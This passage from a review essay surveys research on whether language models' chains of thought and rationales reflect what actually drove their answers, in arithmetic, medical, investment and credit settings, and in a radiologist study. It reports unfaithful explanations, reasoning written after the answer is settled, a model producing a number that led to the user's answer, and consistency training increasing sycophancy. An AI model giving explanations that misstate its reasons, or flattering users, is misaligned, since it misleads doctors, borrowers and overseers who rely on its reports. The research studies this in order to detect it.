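Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and most people describe carrying the 1. It learns to do addition as training adjusts its internal connections until it gives the right totals. Nobody shows it which internal steps to use, and its explanation doesn't have to match the steps it learned.

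Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about training in general in *Position*. The usual training methods score each response separately. For example, the training material might contain the question "What is 36 + 59?" with the answer 95, and the question "How do you add 36 and 59?" with a description of carrying the 1. A model can do well on both because the scoring doesn't compare its two responses.

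Their proposal is to add such a comparison. In its simplest form, training would maximise

usual score + λ × consistency

where consistency measures how well related responses fit together, and λ sets how much that counts. For example, a model that claims to ignore a patient's sex when recommending a painkiller would lose points if its recommendation changed when only the sex did.

This could make explanations more accurate about which facts matter. It wouldn't necessarily correct the model's account of how it adds 36 and 59, because the school method and the model's own method give the same totals, so comparing behaviour can't distinguish them. Pres and colleagues also discuss training models to describe their internal mechanisms, which would address this problem more directly. They warn, citing earlier work, that consistency training can make models built for experiments more likely to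 agree with the user.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

Unlike the account of carrying the 1, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might seem less likely to be an explanation made up afterwards. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring how early a model settles on its answer.

Boppana and colleagues cut a model's chains of thought off at various points and tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They used a probe, which is a small program trained on the model's internal activity. They also made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model read the text so far and judge whether it had committed to an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other language model can, the first model is writing out steps after its answer is largely settled, which Boppana and colleagues call performative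 reasoning.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a particularly hard subset of GPQA. The numbers below compare how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy change through the text. A value near zero means the two rise at similar rates.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

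On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probe did well from the start and the reader caught up later. On the hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer developed at about the same pace as its text. GPT-OSS-120B showed this pattern much less clearly, so a model's text may not track its internal answer even on hard questions. Stopping the models as soon as the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

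"Theater" is a little harsh, since reasons written after a decision can still be worth checking. A long text doesn't show that the answer took much computation, but some signs of hesitation are informative. Boppana and colleagues found that passages where a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift. The timing of the two within a response matched less consistently.

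### Which steps mattered?

Even when a chain of thought does affect the answer, some of its steps may contribute nothing. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each one contributed. They took the text up to a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included:

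importance = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

In a geometry problem, step 220 read "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This step did not change the chance of the final answer. Step 305, which suggested that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, giving it an importance of 0.42. Both steps look like sensible self-checks, so a reader would have little reason to think one mattered more than the other.

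Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a baseline based only on how common such steps are, but scored well below the maximum that the noisy measurements would allow. A model trained for the task came close to that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but stayed far below it when the answer was right.

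No people took part as judges, so a doctor reading about her own field might do better. A step with zero importance isn't necessarily padding, because the model might have reached the same answer without it by another route. Still, someone who finds one step especially convincing shouldn't assume the answer depended on it.

Du and colleagues found that few wrong responses began with the model already committed to a wrong answer. The share was 1–3% with step-by-step thinking switched off, and 12.4% in the one small model they tested with thinking on. Most of the errors developed in the text, where a reader at least has a chance of finding them.

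### Inserting a mistake

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by altering one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. If the model still reached the correct answer, the altered step hadn't determined that answer.

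For Google's small model Gemma 2, the inserted mistake led to a wrong answer more often on harder tasks. It did so in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. A small Llama model showed the same trend. A small reasoning model followed the mistakes less often, with less variation between tasks.

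These figures mix different kinds of mistake, because only the school arithmetic had altered numbers. When Jia and Mu also altered numbers in difficult multistep arithmetic, 64.5% of the answers went wrong, about 16 times the rate for school arithmetic. Of the variation that their statistical model explains, they attribute 98.8% to the task and only 0.8% to the kind of mistake. Difficulty clearly matters, but this split seems to understate the effect of the kind of step altered. On three sets of computational problems that included the same multistep arithmetic, mistakes inserted in words made only 18.6% to 24.2% of the answers wrong.

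Jia and Mu see this as a problem for automated monitoring. On easy tasks, the model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning, and on hard tasks, the model may follow a wrong step before anyone can intervene. The second problem is less worrying for a doctor or borrower, who reads the reasoning before acting on it. If the answer depends on the written steps, a mistake in one of them is a good reason to doubt the answer.

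### When the model needs its reasoning

One reason to take a model's chain of thought seriously is that the model may use it as a scratchpad, as METR describes. This description fits long problems best. A model can do only so much calculation between one word and the next, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. It can't easily omit these steps, though it can omit where an idea came from. Du and colleagues credit both METR and Emmons and colleagues (2025) with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

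The 2026 experiments mostly support this. DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal answer on hard science questions, and inserted mistakes hurt Gemma 2's answers most on problems that were difficult for it. Dhoot's finding that monitoring breaks down on simple tasks is also consistent with this.

The cosine problem shows a limit of this argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine even by writing out more steps, and instead produced a number that led to the user's answer. The written steps are therefore most informative when the model can't answer a problem at once but can solve it by working through it. A reader usually can't tell whether a given question is of this kind.

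The range also changes as models improve. When Du and colleagues turned on thinking in a small model, the share of its responses to mathematics problems that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Boppana and colleagues likewise could predict larger models' answers earlier in the text. One model may have to work through a question whose answer its successor simply recalls, and the successor's explanation could look just as thorough.

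### Recognition and calculation

Many medical questions can be answered mostly from recall. If a patient has the textbook signs of shingles, a capable model may choose the diagnosis almost immediately, and the reasoning it then writes is poor evidence of how it reached that diagnosis. A doctor can still check the claims in that reasoning, but it is much less useful to the patient. Tracing the model's internal computation won't help either of them, because it takes hours and usually fails to produce a satisfactory explanation.

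Written steps are more useful for decisions that depend on a calculation. Suppose a borrower is choosing between two interest-only loans of €200,000. One charges 3.9% a year with no fee, and the other charges 3.6% with a €2,500 fee. A chatbot recommends the lower rate because it saves €600 a year, or €3,000 over five years, which is €500 more than the fee. But the borrower plans to sell the house after three years. She would save only €1,800 in interest, which is less than the fee, so she should take the loan without the fee. She can work this out from the chatbot's steps even if the chatbot chose the loan before writing them.

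## Do medical and financial rationales name the facts that moved the answer?

A patient's medical question includes facts such as age, blood pressure and current medicines, and an AI's rationale usually cites a few of these as the reasons for its advice. If other facts moved the answer, a doctor who checks the rationale will miss them.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test whether a model's explanations name the facts that moved its answers. They change one fact at a time in a question and measure how far the answers shift. Then they measure how often the model's explanations cite each fact as a reason, and compare the two measurements across all the facts in the question. They do this without planting a clue or looking inside the model.

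### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose researchers repeatedly ask a chatbot whether a 58-year-old woman with a painful calf needs a scan for a blood clot. Her notes mention a knee operation two weeks ago, visible swelling and a recent long flight. The chatbot recommends the scan in 90% of its answers. When the researchers delete the operation from the notes and ask again, that falls to 55%.

Matton and colleagues measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The effect of a change is the sum, over all possible answers, of

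P(answer | changed case) × ln[P(answer | changed case) / P(answer | original case)]

If the answers don't change, the effect is zero. For the operation, the effect is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10), or 0.41. The rest of this invented case might look like this.

| Fact removed | Scan recommended afterwards | Effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee operation | 55% | 0.41 | 20% |
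| Swollen calf | 60% | 0.31 | 90% |
| Long flight | 75% | 0.09 | 80% |
| Age | 90% | 0.00 | 10% |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns. It approaches 1 when explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects, and it falls below zero when they mostly cite the facts that matter least. Here it is about 0.1. The operation accounts for most of the shortfall, and the score would rise to about 0.8 if the explanations always cited it.

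A correlation doesn't measure how often explanations cite anything at all. Citation rates of 10%, 9%, 8% and 1% would also give a score of about 0.8, even though nine in ten explanations would leave out the operation. Anyone using the score therefore also needs the table it was calculated from.

In the real experiments, a second language model, GPT-4o, lists the facts, rewrites the question and judges which facts each explanation gives as reasons. Matton and colleagues collect 50 answers to each version of a question. Because that is still a small sample, their statistical model also uses information about similar facts in other questions.

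### Thirty exam questions

The medical test used 30 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. Each described a patient and asked about diagnosis or treatment. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
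| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The oldest and weakest model scored highest, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The scores suggest that the explanations carried some information about which facts affected the answers but were far from reliable. Clinical test results tended to have relatively large effects on all three models' answers, yet the explanations cited some of these results regularly and others rarely.

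One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, and she is alert and oriented when she reaches the hospital. She insists that she is fat and refuses more fluids and, later, her meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment from options that include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the answer, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They cited her vital signs every time and her refusal of treatment 96% of the time, though these had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. A psychiatrist reading such an explanation would recheck her vital signs. If the note about her mental state was wrong, he would not learn from the explanation that the recommendation might depend on it.

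GPT-4o also scored poorly on this question, at 0.13, but that score means much less because hardly anything changed its answers, which left little for an explanation to get right or wrong. Her mental state had one of the largest effects, at only 0.04.

The medical test removed facts but didn't replace them, because Matton and colleagues found it hard to say what effect a small change in a clinical value should have. But deleting a blood pressure of 88/55 is different from replacing it with a normal one, and a doctor may well want to know how the replacement would affect the answer. In a hiring example, where swapping was easy, GPT-3.5 preferred a female candidate for a nursing job in 74% of its answers. When the researchers swapped the two candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70%. The explanations cited skills, traits and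 age, but never gender.

Removing one fact at a time can also make a fact look irrelevant when it isn't. If the notes on the painful calf recorded both the knee operation and the crutches, the model could infer the operation from the crutches, and deleting either one alone might not change its answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with related facts, and suggest removing several at once.

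### Newer models, simpler tests

Two studies from 2026 ran related tests on more MedQA questions. In the first, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. They took one reasoning step at a time, blanked out its content in the question, and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and they interpret this as a sign of unfaithful rationales. This is misleading, because all three models became slightly less accurate when steps were removed. The researchers compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

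*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models, most of them open-weight, to name the key clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions. It then removed each concept from the question, which changed the answer for 23.3% of the concepts. The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomy, at 31.8%.

The rate was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The difficulty of the questions could also explain the gap. In an easy case, several findings point to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses all of them can still be right when any one is removed. On a hard question, the model's answer may already be unstable and can change whichever concept the researchers delete. Consistent with this, the answers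 that varied most between identical runs also changed most often when a concept was deleted.

In the researchers' worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, two of the three concepts counted as having driven the answer are "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Neither appears in the printed case. Both are the model's conclusions, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the case.

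Neither study compares the effect of deleting cited facts with the effect of deleting uncited ones. A 23% rate of changed answers for cited facts would be fairly good if the rate for uncited facts were 2%, but if that rate were also 23%, the citations wouldn't help identify which facts moved the answer. Matton and colleagues' method includes this comparison, so their older results remain the better evidence on whether medical rationales name the right facts. The 2026 results mainly show that newer models can also cite facts whose removal doesn't change the answer.

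One proposed remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a model answer a question and explain its answer, deletes every fact the explanation didn't cite, and asks the question again. If the deletion works, the deleted facts can't influence the final answer. But if the model took a patient's penicillin allergy into account when choosing a prescription and the explanation left it out, the model would choose the second prescription without that information. The method also doesn't address facts that the explanation cites but the model ignores.

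### Investment advice that follows one fact

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether four OpenAI models consider a client's whole situation, as a financial adviser is supposed to. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, investment horizon and other details varied almost independently. Each model divided every client's money among 20 products and gave a rationale each time.

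Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model to predict the recommended allocation from the client's details, rather than changing one fact at a time, and checked which details the prediction relied on. For most of the AI models, the client's self-described risk tolerance accounted for between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Age and investment horizon had a small influence, and income had almost none. The weight was spread more widely for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four.

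A concentration index summarises how the weight is spread across the facts. It is the sum of the squared shares of the weight. If four facts have 25% each, the index is 0.25. If one has 88% and the other three have 4% each, it is 0.78. The index for GPT-4o's allocation to stocks was 0.78, and the simple model explained 88% of the variation in that allocation.

Risk tolerance should matter a great deal, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. They argue that a 30-year-old and a 64-year-old who both call themselves aggressive should not get nearly the same one. This seems right, but older clients are probably less likely to call themselves aggressive, so varying age and risk tolerance independently makes the neglect of age look more serious than it might be in practice.

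Ross and Lo had two other language models compare rationales written with and without a web search, and judge which were more specific and better tailored to the client. These ratings can't show whether the rationales mention that one answer on a form largely determined the allocation. A rationale can score well by discussing a client's debts and income even if neither affected the allocation.

The results for the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, suggest that this danger is real. When the model used web search, the judges found its rationale more relevant to the client's profile in 87% of comparisons. But the average overlap between two clients' portfolios also rose from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the advice itself became less personalized.

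A client can test this kind of adviser by asking again with half the income, and then with retirement in five years instead of 30. If the allocation stays the same after either change, she should ignore any explanation that bases the allocation on the fact she changed.

### Letters written from a credit model's weights

Lenders mostly base loan decisions on a conventional statistical model that estimates the chance of default, not on a language model. Another program calculates how much each factor contributed to that estimate, and a language model then turns the resulting numbers into prose.

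SHAP is a common program for the middle step. It averages how much a factor changes the prediction across all combinations of the other factors, and its weights add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline. For example, if the baseline risk of default is 20%, weights of +25 percentage points for the size of the loan, +10 for missed payments and −5 for income give a risk of 50%.

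A letter based on these weights can be wrong if the language model describes them incorrectly or if the weights don't accurately reflect how the credit model works.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial language models the ranked factors behind a credit model's predictions for loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The language models almost always returned the right set of top factors, though the test required a structured list, which is easier to get right than a letter to an applicant. When they had to work out the ranking themselves, it generally matched the credit model's poorly. A lender therefore shouldn't ask a chatbot to explain a separate credit model's refusal without giving the chatbot the factors' weights.

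In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) had language models write narratives explaining credit-risk predictions for single-family mortgages. The data came from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from American lenders. The narratives reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk. How well a narrative matched the evidence depended more on the credit model and explanation method behind it than on the choice of language model, so switching to a better language model may not solve the problem.

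*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) includes a narrative that badly misstates the reasons for a credit model's prediction. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asks to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the model puts his risk of default at 94%. The narrative attributes this to his age, his income and the purpose of the loan, but according to the weights, all three lowered his risk. The size of the loan had by far the largest weight, and the narrative doesn't mention it. Someone who received this narrative as a refusal letter would not learn that he should have asked for less.

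The narrative got three of its four checkable claims about direction wrong. Pratama and Tseng say this single case isn't an error rate, and their language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The case still shows that telling a model to stick to the supplied factors doesn't guarantee that it will.

Such errors are easy to catch because the correct weights are already on record. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every factor in the narrative was among those supplied, that its direction is right, and that the most important factor appears. If a check fails, the lender can send a standard letter instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has a language model extract each factor's rank, direction and value from the prose, so that a program can compare them with the originals. The model also extracts any added assumption, such as a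 claim that tenants move more often, because the weights can't confirm it.

A letter can also treat applicants unequally even when the weights are correct. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that the language model needs some of the applicant's details to write coherent text. Those details may affect the tone or the advice, even if the credit model never used the applicant's sex or nationality.

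People may not notice errors that a program would catch. Zandi and colleagues also had credit-risk professionals and non-professionals assess narratives on eight qualities relevant to a decision, and the professionals applied stricter standards of evidence. A narrative that satisfies borrowers, who are usually not professionals, may therefore fall short of what a professional would accept. The section "Loan applicants asked to spot a wrong refusal" covers how well borrowers use explanations.

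### When the weights themselves mislead

A refusal letter that copies every weight correctly can still mislead, because different methods give different weights for the same credit model. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which makes small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the results. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently. LIME's top factor, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The "main reason" given in a letter may therefore depend on which method the lender uses.

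This doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because they measure slightly different things. Pratama and Tseng also worry that the weight for income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. That alone isn't a defect, because the same income can reasonably count as a strength for a small loan and a weakness for a large one.

Earlier defaults ranked sixteenth of the credit model's 17 inputs. They added little because the model also received a loan grade, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter based on the model's weights would cite the grade and leave out the default that had probably lowered it. The letter would describe the model accurately but mislead the applicant about why he was refused.

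### Certifying an adviser

A lender could certify that its letters match its weights. If it checks 300 randomly chosen letters and none reverses the direction of a weight, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such letters do, because a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time. The certificate would cover only that version of the software and the kinds of applicants in the sample. It would not show that the weights describe the credit model well.

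A hospital could run the change-one-fact test on a sample of its own cases and publish how often a medical chatbot's explanation left out a fact that moved the answer. It could also run the test for a single patient, which is rarely practical when tracing a model's internal computation. Testing ten facts, with 50 answers to the original case and to each changed version, would take 550 answers. That is too many for a routine question but perhaps not for a decision about surgery. The test would still miss facts that matter only in combination, and it can't detect that someone left an important fact out of the notes.

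Bad advice can also pass these tests. An investment program could truthfully write, "I chose this portfolio almost entirely because you described yourself as aggressive." A client who retires next year would then have a good reason to reject the portfolio.

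## Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning

Doctors can check the claims in a rationale, but only experiments with people can show whether they do. In the experiment with the most favourable result so far, by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists got more diagnoses right when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step than when it gave little or no explanation.

### Four groups and twenty patients

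Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The journal's readers pick from a list of answers, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, which is closer to their normal work and makes lucky guesses rarer. Scoring was strict enough that "metabolic toxicity" counted as wrong for a patient with manganese poisoning, but counting partly right answers as correct led to similar findings.

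The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had received the text and images of each case with one of three prompts, "Diagnose the patient", "Diagnose the patient by listing and explaining diagnoses", or "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step". They left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

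| What the group saw | Radiologists | AI's diagnosis right | Gain over no AI (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Plain diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the chain of thought clearly improved accuracy over working without AI. Accuracy was also 7.2 percentage points higher with it than with the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than with the list. A gain of 7.2 points means about 7 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, which would be a lot for a change in prompt wording. But the interval for that gain runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

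The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose among them by asking its doctors would have missed the difference.

The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which is old by current standards. The published article says the experiment took place in late 2025, but it was probably earlier, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same main results in March 2025.

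### One patient, three diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues print all three outputs for one patient, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years. The eye had been painful and inflamed for four days. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and damage to the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and to get tissue for a diagnosis. The correct answer was uveal melanoma, a cancer of the middle layer of the eye.

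When asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed metastatic ocular melanoma. When asked only for a diagnosis, it gave metastatic cancer that had probably started in the right eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma" (the choroid is part of the eye's middle layer). Its list of possible diagnoses left out melanoma. The list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, and also included lymphoma, sarcoma, sarcoidosis and another inflammatory condition.

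A radiologist who copied the advice without reading any of the reasoning would therefore have done best with the chain of thought. The main difficulty in interpreting the experiment is that asking a model for its reasoning also changes its answer, so the groups differed in both the explanations they saw and the diagnoses they received.

In the example, even the plain diagnosis gave some reasons, mentioning the patient's history of eye trouble and the pattern of spread. Spitzer and colleagues describe the explanations in the plain format as absent, very brief or a paraphrase of the case. The plain outputs averaged 63 words and the chains of thought 189, so the 7.2-point gain is better described as the advantage of long explanations over short ones or none.

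Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did worse because it named five possibilities without explicit reasoning for each, but in their own example every diagnosis on the list comes with a reason why it fits or doesn't. Fok and Weld conjecture that people choosing among options need reasons for more than one of them, which would lead us to expect the list to do better. The result doesn't refute this conjecture, because comparing five diagnoses can't lead anyone to one that isn't listed, but it does suggest that covering alternatives isn't enough.

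For this patient, the chain of thought contained six supporting points. One was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes only the fact that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue, with no laboratory result. An attentive radiologist could have noticed this. If radiologists routinely read that closely, their responses to faulty advice should reflect it.

### Did the reasoning help them catch mistakes?

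Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. According to *Medical diagnoses* (2026), LMU University Hospital's press release about the experiment, this reasoning made doctors "more likely to recognize errors", while short answers and lists without explanations can lead to misplaced confidence.

The experiment recorded how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's, and the researchers also judged whether each explanation was correct.

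| Share of answers matching the AI's | Plain diagnosis | List (first item) | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a chain of thought agreed with it 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for those who saw the plain diagnosis. The chain of thought therefore didn't visibly protect them from errors any better than the plain diagnosis did. It did far better than the list, and the claim about catching errors holds only for the comparison with the list. These figures don't suggest that plain diagnoses fostered misplaced confidence.

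The figures for correct diagnoses also fit the claim poorly. Radiologists shown the chain of thought accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was faulty than when it was correct. If they were using the reasoning to test the diagnosis, faulty reasoning should have put some of them off. Perhaps they recognised the right answer and reasonably didn't care how the AI had reached it, but then they weren't judging the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

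These results depend on very few AI mistakes. GPT-4 got four of the 20 patients wrong with the chain of thought and five with the plain diagnosis, and the first item on its list was wrong for seven. The 23 radiologists shown the chain of thought therefore gave 92 answers on patients GPT-4 got wrong, and about 28 of those answers repeated its error. With only four mistakes, a single unusually convincing or unconvincing one could have changed that rate substantially, so the study could easily have missed a modest real benefit.

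The wrong diagnoses also concerned partly different patients. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to the right diagnosis for the woman with melanoma, which makes it harder to reject than a diagnosis that makes no sense. Mistakes of this kind may explain some of the list's poor results. Spitzer and colleagues instead suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking beyond it. That would explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they so often chose the first item, even though the right diagnosis was second for three of the seven patients.

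The radiologists gave no answer before they saw the AI's advice, so those who matched it may have reached the same answer on their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before they saw an AI's answer and its sources. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 64.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They did examine the sources, and were misled when these seemed to support a wrong answer. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

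*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an earlier experiment with 85 clinicians, was also less encouraging than the radiology result. It compared written explanations of medical images with heat maps and with a combination of the two. The clinicians strongly preferred the written explanations but tended to rely on them too much, which led to more diagnostic errors.

### Separating the reasoning from the answer

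Some of the 7.2-point gain may have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses, since it got one more patient right with the chain of thought than with the plain prompt. That difference is far too small to show that step-by-step prompting improves GPT-4 in general. Even if it was luck, it could still have contributed to the gain, because these were the diagnoses the radiologists worked with.

As a rough estimate, if radiologists diagnose 90% of patients correctly when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong, one more correct AI diagnosis out of 20 would raise a group's average accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points (55% of 5). More than a third of the gain over the plain diagnosis could have come from this, even if nobody had read the reasoning.

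The chain of thought was right for three more patients than the first item on the list. By the same calculation, this accounts for 8.3 points of the 9.7-point difference. That estimate is too high, because a radiologist could still pick the second item when it was correct. Even so, the explanation itself may account for little of the difference.

Spitzer and colleagues knew about this problem but varied the prompts on purpose, because a doctor who asks a real chatbot for its reasoning also gets a different answer. Their comparison is a fair test for a hospital deciding which prompt to use. To find out whether the reasoning itself improved the radiologists' judgement, they had to adjust for the differences in the answers afterwards, and not all of the adjustments gave the same result.

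The most favourable analysis takes into account whether each diagnosis and each explanation was correct. The chain of thought still does better than the plain diagnosis, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.504 (95% interval 0.094 to 0.914). This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7, enough to raise a radiologist from 70% correct to 79%. The advantage over the list is larger. This is evidence that GPT-4's accuracy doesn't explain all of the chain of thought's advantage. But the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses alike, so it would miss any difference between formats in how tempting the mistakes were.

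Another analysis adjusts for how long the radiologists took and for the length of both the AI's output and their own answers. After this adjustment, the chain of thought leads the plain diagnosis by only 2.5 points, a difference the researchers calculate by subtraction and report without a significance test. Length and format were closely related in this experiment, so it is hard to say whether the adjustment removes a distortion or part of the effect.

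When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the lead over working without AI was 15.1 points. The article also reports a statistically insignificant lead of 7.0 points over the plain diagnosis. But it gives the same number and interval for a comparison with the group that had no AI, so one of the two must be a mistake.

The most direct check keeps only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation.

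| What the group saw | Correct diagnoses in these cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Plain diagnosis | 89.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 95.8% |
| Chain of thought | 94.0% |

(The sentence that reports these results gives two figures for the plain diagnosis, but 77.6% is also the figure for no AI, where it makes more sense.)

In this check, the chain of thought had no significant effect, and the list did slightly better. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just eight patients. For example, the 24 radiologists without AI would have given 192 answers, and 149 correct answers would be 77.6%. Scores of 90% and above also suggest that the AI was right about nearly all of these patients. The check therefore provides little evidence about wrong advice, and it could have missed a moderate benefit when the advice was right. Spitzer and colleagues add that it leaves out the cases in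 which the AI's support made the most difference.

A benefit is still plausible, but its size is uncertain. Better diagnoses from GPT-4 probably account for part of the 7.2 points. Much of the rest may have come from radiologists being more willing to accept correct diagnoses, especially those with faulty explanations.

Chance could also have played a part. Each group had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones could have shifted the average, and the experiment had no round without AI help that would have revealed this. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish. If impatient radiologists were more likely to quit when they had 189 words to read for each patient, the chain-of-thought group would have ended up with more careful radiologists.

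### Rejecting a diagnosis without finding the right one

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. They would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The published figures partly show where the radiologists went wrong. With the chain of thought, GPT-4 was right for 80% of the patients, and the radiologists agreed with at least 90.8% of those diagnoses, which made them correct in about 73% of all cases. Since their overall accuracy stayed below GPT-4's 80%, they can have added at most 7 points from the 20% of cases where it was wrong. They therefore found the right diagnosis for fewer than 37% of those patients, though they rejected GPT-4's wrong one about 70% of the time. In at least nearly half of those rejections, they must have chosen another wrong diagnosis.

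An explanation can show a doctor that a diagnosis doesn't fit without giving her a better one. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, so experiments with two options make catching errors look more valuable than it would be in a radiology department. But in practice, an unsure radiologist can order another scan or ask a colleague, and a doubt that leads her to do so is useful even if her first guess is wrong.

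GPT-4's superiority is weaker evidence about radiology than it seems. In the printed example, the text already states what the scans showed, so much of the work was interpreting a written summary, whereas radiologists normally have to find the abnormalities themselves. The participants were also specialists, and people with less training may use a rationale quite differently (see "Skin images judged by the public and by primary care doctors").

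### The same advice with and without reasons

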